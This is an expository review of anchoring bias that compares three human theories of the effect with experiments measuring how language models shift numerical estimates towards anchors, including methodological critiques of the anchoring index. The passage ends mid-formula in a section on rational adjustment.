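# Testing Which Human Theory of Anchoring, If Any, Fits Language Models

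## Anchoring, its measurement and the three theories

Anchoring is a shift in a person's numerical estimate towards a number, called the anchor, that they have seen or considered beforehand. Psychologists have found the effect in answers to trivia questions, house appraisals, negotiations and judges' decisions, but they still disagree about what causes it. Language models also shift their estimates towards numbers in the text they receive, though this may or may not happen for any of the reasons psychologists have proposed for people. Finding out requires some knowledge of how the human experiments work.

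Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, reported the experiment that made the effect famous. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this difference.

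In a second demonstration, the anchor came from the participants' own arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who read the problem as 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 and 512 among those who read it as 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that in both demonstrations people start from an initial value and adjust it too little.

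### Two ways to present an anchor

The standard procedure follows the wheel experiment. Participants first answer a comparative question, whether the quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, and then an absolute question, in which they estimate the quantity. The experimenter has to pick anchors that are neither absurd nor too close to what people would answer anyway. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for everyone else. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that reruns classic psychology experiments on language models, the calibration group had 53 Berkeley students, the anchored group had 103, and there were 15 quantities. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter with instructions for classroom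 demonstrations, instead sets the anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean.

Both rules base the anchors on what a particular population believes. A number at the 85th percentile of Berkeley students' estimates in the 1990s may be far outside the range of a model's unanchored answers, or in the middle of it, so the original anchors may be more or less extreme for a model than they were for the students.

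The comparative question also makes people consider the anchor as a possible answer. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested whether a number could shift an estimate without that step. In a study of 549 students, all but a control group received an identification number between 1928 and 1935, and everyone later estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Some students had only checked whether their number was in red or blue ink, while others had compared it with the number of physicians, as in the standard procedure. The effect was small in the ink group (a correlation of 0.16) and fairly large in the comparison group (0.48). In another study, students who copied out 35 numbers around 4,500 gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer, but copying seven numbers made no reliable difference.

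In the identification-number study, 79% of participants said the number had no effect on their answer, yet their average estimate was 322 physicians, compared with 221 for people who saw no number.

Psychologists use the term numeric priming for a shift in an estimate caused by mere exposure to a number. The matching test for a language model has a single step, in which an irrelevant number comes before the question. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms, and compared the answers with those to the same question alone. For the two-step version, they first asked whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, allowing only "Higher" or "Lower" as a reply, and then asked for the number.

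### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman's measure of the effect, the anchoring index, is the distance between the two groups' median estimates as a share of the distance between their anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group compares the length of a river with 100 miles and another compares it with 500 miles. The first group's median estimate is 220 miles and the second group's is 380. The medians differ by 160 and the anchors by 400, so the index is 160/400 = 0.40. The index would be 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the medians differed by as much as the anchors. In the wheel experiment, it is 20/55, or about 0.36. Medians work better than means here because estimates of unknown quantities often include a few enormous values, which would pull a mean upwards.

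Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean index of 0.49 across their questions. *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online experiment with about 13,000 predictions, found 0.61 and attributes the higher figure partly to its anchors, which usually contained real information about the quantity's past size. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

The index measures how far estimates move, but it can't be used to identify the cause. In the river example, suppose every person would have answered 300 miles without an anchor, and forms a weighted average with 40% of the weight on the anchor and 60% on the original 300. The low group then answers 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 300 = 220, and the high group answers 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 300 = 380. These are the same medians as before, and they would be sensible answers if the anchor came from a reliable source. An index of 0.40 is therefore compatible with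 a bias in memory, a search that stops early or a fair reading of the evidence. A model that scores 0.45 has matched the size of the human effect, but not necessarily its cause.

Changes to the formula also matter when comparing published figures. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index because their models moved away from the anchors on a few questions, so an index of −0.45 counts as 0.45. For the one-step test they use the relative error, the average size of the change in the answer as a fraction of the answer without the anchor, which also ignores direction. Random variation alone can raise it. If a model answers 8 kilograms once and 10 the next time, with no anchor in either prompt, the relative error is 0.25. Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored only if the difference is statistically significant, which removes most of the random variation but would still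 let through a consistent shift away from the anchor.

### How solid the human effect is

*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pools the raw data of 96 studies, with 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people on 412 questions. It sorts anchors into four kinds: openly random numbers, numbers given without explanation, numbers with some relevance to the question, and numbers that people generate themselves, such as 100°C when asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. The usual comparative question uses the second kind, a number that is neither openly irrelevant nor plainly informative. A participant may reasonably suspect that the experimenter chose it for a reason.

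That suspicion seems to account for part of the effect. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The effect was smaller or absent for random numbers and for numbers that people merely saw in passing, which is hard to reconcile with the wheel of fortune results and those of Wilson and colleagues. Comparisons across studies can mislead, since studies with random anchors may differ in other ways. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied such features directly in an experiment with 1,968 participants, and also found weaker effects for anchors that carried less information about the answer.

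The human benchmark for language models therefore differs for each kind of anchor. It also describes groups rather than individuals. Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait, so a person who follows the anchor on one question is not reliably more likely to follow it on the next.

### Three theories of one effect

The dataset paper also notes that no theory of anchoring is generally accepted. The three that have most shaped the experiments can be compared using one example, in which two groups estimate how much a giraffe weighs. Before estimating, one group judges whether the weight is higher or lower than 500 pounds, and the other judges whether it is higher or lower than 3,000 pounds.

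Under the adjustment theory, people begin at the anchor and move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which people test the current value, add or subtract something if it fails, test again, and stop at the first value that passes. For example, someone who finds anything from 1,000 to 2,500 pounds plausible would stop near 1,000 when starting from 500 and near 2,500 when starting from 3,000.

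The selective accessibility theory explains anchoring by what people retrieve from memory. When asked whether a giraffe weighs more or less than 3,000 pounds, people look for reasons it might be that heavy, and think of its height and huge neck. If the anchor is 500 pounds, they think of its thin legs. They still recall these facts easily when they are then asked to estimate the weight, so they base the estimate on a one-sided sample of what they know. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, defend a version of this view in which an anchor makes the features it shares with the target easier to retrieve and the conflicting features harder.

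In the theory of scale distortion, an anchor changes the number people use to express their idea of the giraffe, but not the idea itself. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, illustrate the theory with a more extreme anchor. A weight of 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable for a giraffe until a person thinks about 15 pounds, and then it seems far too much. The person therefore settles on a smaller number while still picturing the same animal.

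All three theories predict that the 500-pound group will give lower estimates than the 3,000-pound group, but none predicts how large the gap will be. Repeating the basic experiment on people or models therefore cannot distinguish between the theories, however many questions it includes. Their predictions differ only when the experimenter changes something else. If people stop adjusting too early, more time to adjust should weaken anchoring. If anchoring depends on relevant facts, an anchor about the giraffe's height should have little effect on estimates of its weight. If the anchor changes only how people use the numbers, the effect should disappear when they answer without pounds, for instance by choosing another animal that weighs the same.

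The three theories do not cover every possible cause of anchoring. Lewis and colleagues propose another, a reluctance to give answers that feel extreme, and numeric priming does not require any of the three processes. More than one of these processes could also operate in the same person.

### What a language model does with a question

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In sampling, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An estimate such as "1,800 pounds" takes several of these random picks, so asking the same question again can produce a different number.

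Researchers use this variation in place of a group of participants. Huang and colleagues asked most of their models each two-step question 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one, then compared the answers. These samples are only loosely comparable to a human sample, because they all come from one network with fixed settings, whereas a hundred students know different things about Norway. The spread of the model's answers also depends partly on how the program draws the tokens. Where the developer gives access to the probabilities, researchers can read them directly instead of sampling, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). This can reveal a shift too small to change the most common answer.

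Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests, which may teach it to treat whatever a user mentions as relevant. If a base model shows no anchoring on a question and its instruction-tuned version does, the later training is the likely cause. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, a stretch of intermediate text, before the final answer. A trace may list facts about giraffes, which closely resembles selective accessibility, or try one weight after another, which closely resembles adjustment. But the trace is also output, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

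Language models differ most from human participants in memory. The earlier conversation stays in the model's input as text, including the comparative question, the exact anchor and the model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower". The model can therefore copy the anchor's digits when it answers the absolute question. A person may have forgotten the number by then and kept only an impression of it.

A language model starts each new conversation without any trace of the last one, unless the product has a memory feature. The same model can therefore receive the high anchor and the low anchor in separate runs without one run affecting the other. An experimenter can also delete the comparative question before asking for the estimate, or change the model's recorded reply from "Higher" to "Lower", and leave every other word in place.

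## How strongly language models anchor

A theory of anchoring in language models has to explain how large the effect is, on which questions it appears, and what makes it grow or shrink. Published measurements differ on all three, partly because the models have changed and partly because researchers chose their questions and computed their results in different ways.

### Eleven models from 2024 and 2025

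SynAnchors, the question set of Huang and colleagues, contains 60 two-step questions and 40 one-step questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a reasoning trace before answering, drafted the questions from human examples. Annotators kept those whose answers models were unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is. The anchors in the two-step questions lie between half and twice the true value. For example, avocado farms worldwide use about 6.9 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. One-step anchors can be much further from the true value. The line "The number of notifications on your phone: 514" comes before the Eiffel Tower question, whose answer is 15 centimetres.

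Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers per condition from most models and dropped the highest and lowest 15%. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For a one-step question, they required a significant difference and a relative error above 0.2. Under these rules, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, to 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small one. The average anchoring index on two-step questions ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34.

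The 60.5% figure for the smallest model rests on only 38 of the 100 questions. Huang and colleagues left out any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group, and this model often failed to give a usable number. Its three percentages (50.0% of two-step questions, 61.1% of one-step questions and 60.5% overall) are consistent only if 2 two-step questions and 36 one-step questions remained. For Llama-3.2-1B, 84 questions remained, so its 57.1% is a more reliable upper end of the range.

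Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models anchor less than small ones, and reasoning models least of all. The one-step results fit this conclusion well: Llama-3.2-1B anchored on 67.5% of the questions, GPT-4o on 12.8% and Qwen3-235B on 5%. In the two-step test, the decline is smaller and less regular. Four models of similar size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), anchored on 38% to 63% of the questions. GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, anchored on 27 of 99 questions overall, and DeepSeek-R1, which does write one, anchored on 25 of 100. That difference is too small to attribute to reasoning.

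Even when few questions count as anchored, the anchors may have affected the rest. The threshold of 0.4 is the bottom of the usual human range, so a question with an index of 0.35 counts as unanchored. The average index, by contrast, overstates anchoring. It ignores the sign, so shifts away from the anchors and chance differences between the two groups of answers add to it instead of cancelling out.

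The one-step rule has a similar weakness. A consistent shift of less than a tenth, in either direction, can be enough to make a question count when random variation alone pushes the relative error past 0.2. So part of the gap between small and large models may reflect how much their answers vary.

All 11 models are also several generations behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models do.

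### The same number from two sources

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested newer models and kept the sign of the index. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan in October 2026, before collecting the main data. The anchoring experiment has 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 300 gives anchors of 450 and 200.

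Each pair of anchors appears in two versions. In one, the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator and includes the usual comparative question. In the other, the prompt attributes the same number to a reliable reference source. This let Jhang compare an irrelevant anchor with an informative one of the same size.

Jhang computes the index from natural logarithms, which makes it a comparison of ratios:

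log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one, apart from rounding. The index is 1 if the estimate after the high anchor is also 2.25 times the estimate after the low one, and 0.5 if it is 1.5 times that estimate.

The table gives the average index for each model when the prompt asked for a single estimate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Answers known" is the share of unanchored estimates, in a ten-question pilot, that Jhang counted as showing knowledge of the true value.

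| Model | Answers known | Random number | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
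| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

On average, the random number did not move the estimates of gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the number came from a reliable source, their estimates moved almost half as far as the anchors did. Averaging either model's anchoring index over both kinds of anchor would hide this difference.

The intervals for Qwen3-8B are too wide to establish that it did the reverse, although on average it followed random numbers almost completely (an index of 0.95) and moved away from reliable ones. Each model answered each question once per condition, so one extreme answer can move the average a long way. If a model answers in millions after the low anchor and in billions after the high one, that question alone has an index of about 8.5 and raises the average over 50 questions by 0.17. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and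 averaged them, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 for random numbers and rose to 0.60 for reliable ones, the latter with an interval well above zero (0.38 to 0.81). The figure of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that small models follow random numbers.

Few of these results are formal tests of a prediction. Under the published plan, a model that already knew too many of the pilot answers could not count towards a confirmed anchoring result. This excluded gpt-6.1-sol and both Gemini configurations. Jhang kept Qwen3-8B only for description. Of the two remaining models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, neither showed a confirmed shift towards the random number. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 largely rules out an average index above 0.1, but the interval for gpt-oss-120b is too wide to rule out much.

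Other researchers have also separated anchors by how informative they are. Jhang describes AnchorBench (Borjigin et al., 2026) as a benchmark that distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and places them in prompts in several ways. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) presented their anchors as facts or as experts' opinions. According to Jhang's summary, the stronger GPT models in their study still anchored when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the hint.

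That need not contradict the finding that larger models anchor less, because the two results concern different kinds of anchors. A stated fact or an expert's opinion is an informative anchor, and the newer models Jhang tested also followed informative anchors. A capable model may discount a number from a slot machine and still give weight to an expert's opinion. Following the expert is harder to defend after the user has said to ignore the hint.

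### Questions the model can already answer

If a model has memorised the answer to a question, an index of 0 on that question is not evidence that the model resists anchors, because the anchor might have affected its answer if it hadn't known it. Similarly, a person asked whether a week has more or fewer than 12 days, and then how many days it has, will answer seven even if anchors sway them on questions they can't answer from memory.

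In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the median anchoring index of gpt-oss-120b was exactly 0 on familiar general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. An average over both kinds would depend mainly on how many of each the experimenter included.

Averaging the anchoring index over all questions can create differences between models that respond to anchors in the same way. Suppose two models each have an index of 0.5 on questions they cannot answer and 0 on questions they can. If one knows 80% of the answers, its average index is 0.10. If the other knows 15%, its average is about 0.43. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the second model is four times as prone to anchoring, but the models differ only in how many answers they know.

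The same arithmetic applies to Jhang's random-number results. If gpt-6.1-sol knew 80% of the main answers, as in the pilot, and the anchors never shifted its answers to those questions, the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to an index of about 0.44 on the other 20%, which is within the usual human range. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 70% known, the figure is about 0.32. The near-zero averages therefore do not rule out substantial anchoring on the questions these models could not answer.

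But knowledge can't fully explain this, because the same models moved when the number came from a reliable source. If gpt-6.1-sol had shifted only on the unknown fifth of the questions, and by as much as the anchors themselves, its average would have been 0.20 instead of 0.43. Either the main questions were harder than the pilot ones, or the model changed known answers when a reliable source contradicted them. In both cases, a number in the prompt could change its estimate on many questions, yet the random number had no visible effect on the average.

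The high shares of known answers also show how quickly a question set becomes outdated. Huang and colleagues chose questions that models could not answer and ran tests to check. By late 2026, gpt-6.1-sol could answer most of the questions in a pilot that took six of its ten questions from SynAnchors. Newer models may have learned more facts, or their training text may include the dataset, which is public and lists the true values. Jhang rejected 24 of the 60 two-step questions in SynAnchors for other reasons: 19 had no factual answer because they concerned matters such as preferences or bargaining, three were ambiguous, and two had clearly questionable true values.

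Models can't have memorised answers to questions that have no factual answer, which is an advantage in testing for anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts an experiment in which legal professionals tossed dice before choosing a sentence. In its version, a line reporting the sum of two dice, from 2 to 12, comes before a fixed description of a shoplifting case. The average sentence chosen by Jev, an AI decision model, changed with the sum, even though Jev had picked the correct option in all 500 responses to each of nine trick questions with tempting wrong answers. This is a counterexample to any claim that recent models disregard random numbers.

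### How the experiment changes the result

A researcher who tests a model for anchoring has to choose a prompt, a pair of anchors, a set of questions and a way of handling strange answers. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tried many reasonable combinations of these choices and computed an anchoring index for each. The design combines:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
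- three system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation: one with a human persona, one with an incentive, and none
- three anchor distances: high, medium and low
- three ways of delivering the anchor: in a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidentally
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers: include them or exclude them

This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 combinations, with indices ranging from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could choose which combinations to report and conclude that language models anchor as people do, do not anchor, or move away from anchors. Vaccaro notes that the chosen results could even cover three models from different families, which would look like a robustness check.

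The wide range makes a single index from a single prompt weak evidence about a model, but it is not evidence that anchoring in models is unreal. Vaccaro offers the exercise only as an illustration. The lowest and highest of 2,430 values will be far apart even if most are close together. Some of the combinations are also different treatments. People respond less to a number they see in passing than to one they have compared with the quantity they are estimating, so an equally broad study of people would produce a spread too. The range doesn't show which of the six choices matters most, because every index reflects all six at once.

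Anchor distance could have this effect because it is the denominator of the index. Suppose chance alone separates the two medians by 20 units. The index is 0.05 if the anchors are 400 units apart and 0.5 if they are 40 units apart, so closely spaced anchors can produce a "human-sized" effect from noise. Spreading the anchors further apart makes the index less sensitive to chance, but eventually one of them becomes absurd. On 3% to 4% of the invented-quantity questions in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120b gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger than an implausibly small anchor.

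Excluding those enormous estimates as outliers would remove a real response to the anchor from the results. Taking the median for each question limits their influence but hides that the model sometimes behaves completely differently, so the researcher needs to count the outliers separately.

The form of the answer matters too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates with and without an anchor on an 11-point percentage scale. If the points are 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, a shift from 46% to 54% disappears, because both round to 50%, while a smaller shift from 44% to 46% appears as ten points. In Jhang's experiment, gpt-oss-120b had an average index of 0.04 for random numbers when it gave one estimate and 0.20 when it gave five weighted ones. Only the second figure has an interval that excludes zero (0.03 to 0.42).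 The difference between the two figures is too uncertain to establish that the format changed the model's susceptibility, but a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which format they used.

The size of the effect can vary considerably between tasks, even for the same model. GPT-4o's anchoring index averaged 0.34 on the two-step SynAnchors questions but was only 0.13 in the pricing scenario of *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*. In that scenario, GPT-4.5 had an index of 0.06, and the remaining models gave identical answers under every anchor, with a standard deviation of 0. The anchor may have had no influence on those models, or it may have caused a shift that only the log-probabilities would show.

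### What a theory would have to explain

The safest starting point is that a model's knowledge affects how strongly it anchors. Models tend to keep an answer they know when the competing number is irrelevant, and at least one model returns almost exactly the anchor when it can know nothing about the quantity. All three human theories can explain this pattern, so an experiment that only compares easy and hard questions will not distinguish between them. Under adjustment, a known answer leaves a very narrow range of acceptable values. Under selective accessibility, a model that recalls the answer does not need to assemble an estimate from related facts. Under scale distortion, a remembered number does not need to be translated from a vague impression of size.

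Three of the six configurations anchored more when the number came from a reliable source than when it came from a random generator. The index was about 0.47 higher for gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.18 higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort. All three intervals exclude zero. The other three configurations showed no clear difference in this direction, so the effect is not general to language models. Any theory of the three that showed it has to include a step where the description of a number affects how much weight the number gets. This step is not central to any of the human theories, although people also anchor more on informative numbers.

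Comparing an answer with an anchor seems to matter more than merely seeing the anchor, at least in the larger models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B each anchored on a much larger share of two-step questions than of one-step questions, which resembles the human pattern. The two smallest models showed the opposite pattern. However, Huang and colleagues used different thresholds for the two tests, and the irrelevant one-step anchors were often much further from the correct answer. A fair test would put the same number before the same question, with and without the comparison, and measure both effects with the same signed index.

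The value of the index and the ranking of models by size or reasoning ability are much less dependable. A theory that explains why a model's index is 0.45 may only be explaining the effect of the anchors one research team chose.

The direction of the anchoring effect can also vary. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested eight models on finding security flaws in computer code, a task further from numerical estimation than those in the other studies. Anchors changed how many of the real flaws the models found. Six models shifted in the expected direction, GPT shifted in the opposite one, and Mistral's direction depended on the type of anchor. Several of GPT's differences were not statistically significant. However, changing the randomness of sampling reversed the direction in only two of 42 comparisons across the biases in the study, so chance is unlikely to explain every shift in the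 unexpected direction. A theory in which estimates always move towards the anchor would need an additional process to explain such cases.

These results also make the human theories harder to test on current models. Most of the classic experiments try to weaken anchoring, for instance by giving people more time or a different kind of anchor, so they need an effect large enough to weaken. Random numbers barely move the average estimates of gpt-6.1-sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the available factual questions. Numbers from reliable sources do move them, but following a reliable source is often sensible. Estimates of invented quantities shift greatly, but the anchor may be the only information the model has about them. The most useful questions are ones where a model knows something relevant but not the answer, and researchers have to find these separately for each model.

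## Adjustment from the anchor

The adjustment theory is the most specific account of what happens between the anchor and the estimate. In this account, people move through a series of candidate values, so anything that lets the series run longer should take the estimate further from the anchor. Language models that write a reasoning trace seem well suited to testing this, because an experimenter can read, lengthen or cut short the text between question and answer. It is less clear that this text serves the same function as adjustment in people.

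### The loop and its arithmetic

In the adjustment loop, people start at the anchor and keep moving until they reach a value that seems plausible. In the river example, with anchors of 100 and 500 miles, a person who finds any length from 250 to 350 miles plausible would move up from 100 and stop at 250, or move down from 500 and stop at 350. The anchoring index is (350 − 250) ÷ (500 − 100) = 0.25, although the person's beliefs about the river are the same in both cases.

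In this simple version, the index is the width of the plausible range divided by the distance between the anchors, provided both anchors lie outside the range. People who know more about rivers have a narrower range and so a smaller index. More extreme anchors also lower the index, because the stopping points do not change. With anchors of 50 and 1,050 miles, it falls to 0.10. An anchor inside the range passes the test immediately, and the person repeats it as their estimate.

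In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler and colleagues add time to the loop. The distance a person has moved from the anchor after time t is

adjustment(t) = ⌊t ÷ pause⌋ × strength, while t < number × pause

adjustment(t) = number × strength, from then on

"Strength" is the size of a step, "pause" is the time each step takes and "number" is how many steps the person makes. The brackets round down, because an unfinished step doesn't count. Suppose the person in the river example makes three steps of 50 miles, each taking two seconds. After three seconds, they have made one step and would answer 150 or 450, an index of 0.75. After five seconds, they would answer 200 or 400, an index of 0.50. From six seconds on, the index stays at 0.25. Interrupting people early should strengthen anchoring, and extra time after the last step should have no effect.

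### Incentives and the direction of adjustment

If people adjust from the anchor, those who want to be accurate should reject more candidate values and end up further from it. Tversky and Kahneman found no such effect when they paid participants for accuracy, and most later researchers found none either. Many psychologists therefore stopped using adjustment to explain results from the standard procedure and turned to selective accessibility, which involves no adjustment for extra effort to prolong.

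Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, defended adjustment as the explanation for anchors people generate themselves. An American asked when George Washington became president may think of 1776, know that the answer must be later, and adjust upward. Epley and Gilovich found that incentives moved estimates further from self-generated anchors but not from anchors the experimenter provided. They concluded that the two kinds of anchor work through different processes.

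Other studies have not supported some of the related evidence. In a replication that Röseler and colleagues cite, neither warning people about anchoring nor giving them a second mental task changed the strength of the effect. Epley and Gilovich found that people with depleted mental resources adjusted less, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports no increase in anchoring among people woken at night.

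Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed a different reason for the contrast between the two kinds of anchor. Someone who sees the number 500,000 and then estimates how many hairs a buffalo has might guess 520,000. If they can then win money for accuracy, they may worry that they have adjusted too far, or in the wrong direction, and move back. Others will move further away, and the two changes cancel out. A person who starts from 1776 does not doubt which direction to adjust in.

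Simmons and colleagues tested this with 249 students and ten questions. Some students were told, for example, that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles, while others had to judge whether it was longer or shorter. Some could also win $100 for the most accurate estimates. Among students who knew the direction, the prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions. Among the rest, it made no reliable difference. The average index, which Simmons and colleagues calculated from means, was 0.32 when students knew the direction and 0.51 when they didn't. Part of that gap exists because people who know the direction rarely move the wrong way.

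In another of their experiments, 127 students answered eight questions and could then revise each estimate, with greater accuracy improving their chance of a prize. When the anchor was obviously wrong, such as 85°F for Montreal in December, students moved their estimates further away from it, by 0.26 standard deviations on average. When the anchor was plausible, they moved their estimates slightly back towards it, by 0.07.

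These experiments are good evidence that people use effort to correct an estimate they already have. They are weaker evidence that people reached that estimate by adjusting from the anchor, because they could have reached it another way and still corrected it with effort.

People may also stop adjusting early for reasons unrelated to what they know about the quantity. In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment the task allowed. The limit did not affect the right answer, so a plausibility test based only on the quantity would not produce this result.

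### Time pressure and eye movements

Earlier studies of time pressure gave mixed results, and none had a published analysis plan. Röseler and colleagues ran four studies that each had one, with 898 people in total.

| Task and form of answer | People | Time limit | Usual anchoring effect | Stronger with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths, typed | 180 | 2 minutes in total, or none | Yes | No |
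| Distances between cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds per question | No, reversed | No |
| Number of letters in a grid, choice of two answers | 60 | 1 second, or none | No | No |
| General knowledge, typed | 368 | 7 seconds per question, or none | Yes | No |

They pooled all four and estimated the correlation between time pressure and anchoring at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.086. They concluded that psychologists should discard the current version of the theory.

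The case is weaker than four failed tests suggest. Two of the studies changed the answer format so that people could respond quickly, and in both the usual anchoring effect disappeared, so time pressure had no effect to strengthen. In the river study, the time limit cut the median duration from 266 to 124 seconds, but most people under pressure answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions. That is roughly 7 to 10 seconds per question, compared with about 9 seconds in the group without a limit, so the limit may not have made people think less about each question.

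The general-knowledge study is the best of the four tests. People under time pressure took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for the others. The anchors had a large effect in both groups, and the effect was not reliably larger under pressure. A defender of the theory could still argue that people finish adjusting within four seconds, or take the same steps more quickly when they have to. Röseler and colleagues accept that the theory has never specified how long a step takes, which makes it hard to refute with response times.

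The reversed effect in the city study is a different kind of problem for the loop. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km, and on average people went past the true distance. Someone who stops at the first plausible value should end up on the anchor's side of the truth, unless their steps are very large. But the task may have encouraged overshooting. The anchor was given as a hint that included the direction, and the line showed how much room was left. Someone who reads that a distance is more than 300 km and sees a line that ends at 1,300 km may just choose a point well inside the remaining stretch.

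Röseler and colleagues keep a form of adjustment but propose that people move back and forth, as Simmons and colleagues had also suggested. This version fits the results better but predicts less, since it no longer implies that people given more time will move further from the anchor.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, looked for signs of both processes in people's eyes. They treated wide pupils and infrequent blinking as signs of the effort that adjustment requires. They treated more frequent and larger eye movements, with less time spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen, as signs of the anchor-guided search that selective accessibility predicts.

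In the first experiment, with 97 people, anchors produced the expected eye movements when participants estimated prices or quantities from a display. The signs of effort appeared only for prices, and the change in pupil size was not significant at the 5% level. In the second experiment, 31 people answered general-knowledge questions with anchors at different distances from the typical estimate. With more distant anchors, they took longer to answer, had slightly wider pupils, blinked slightly less, and gave estimates further from the anchor.

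The last of these results is weak evidence of adjustment, because people who ignored the anchors completely would also give estimates further from distant anchors than from near ones. The effects on the eyes accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Wide pupils can reflect arousal as well as effort, and participants reported more arousal with distant anchors. The experiments are compatible with both processes operating together, but they don't establish either.

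### Stopping early to save effort

Insufficient adjustment looks like a failing under the original theory. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder and colleagues (2017) argue that stopping the adjustment early can be the best use of limited time.

In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change. They accept the new value if, given what they know, it is more probable than the current one. If it is less probable, they accept it with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the current one's, so they accept a value that is half as probable half the time. Individual steps can therefore go in the wrong direction, but over many steps the influence of the anchor disappears.

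It disappears quickly at first and then more slowly. If a fraction r of the bias survives each step, then on average

estimate after t steps ≈ rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × x

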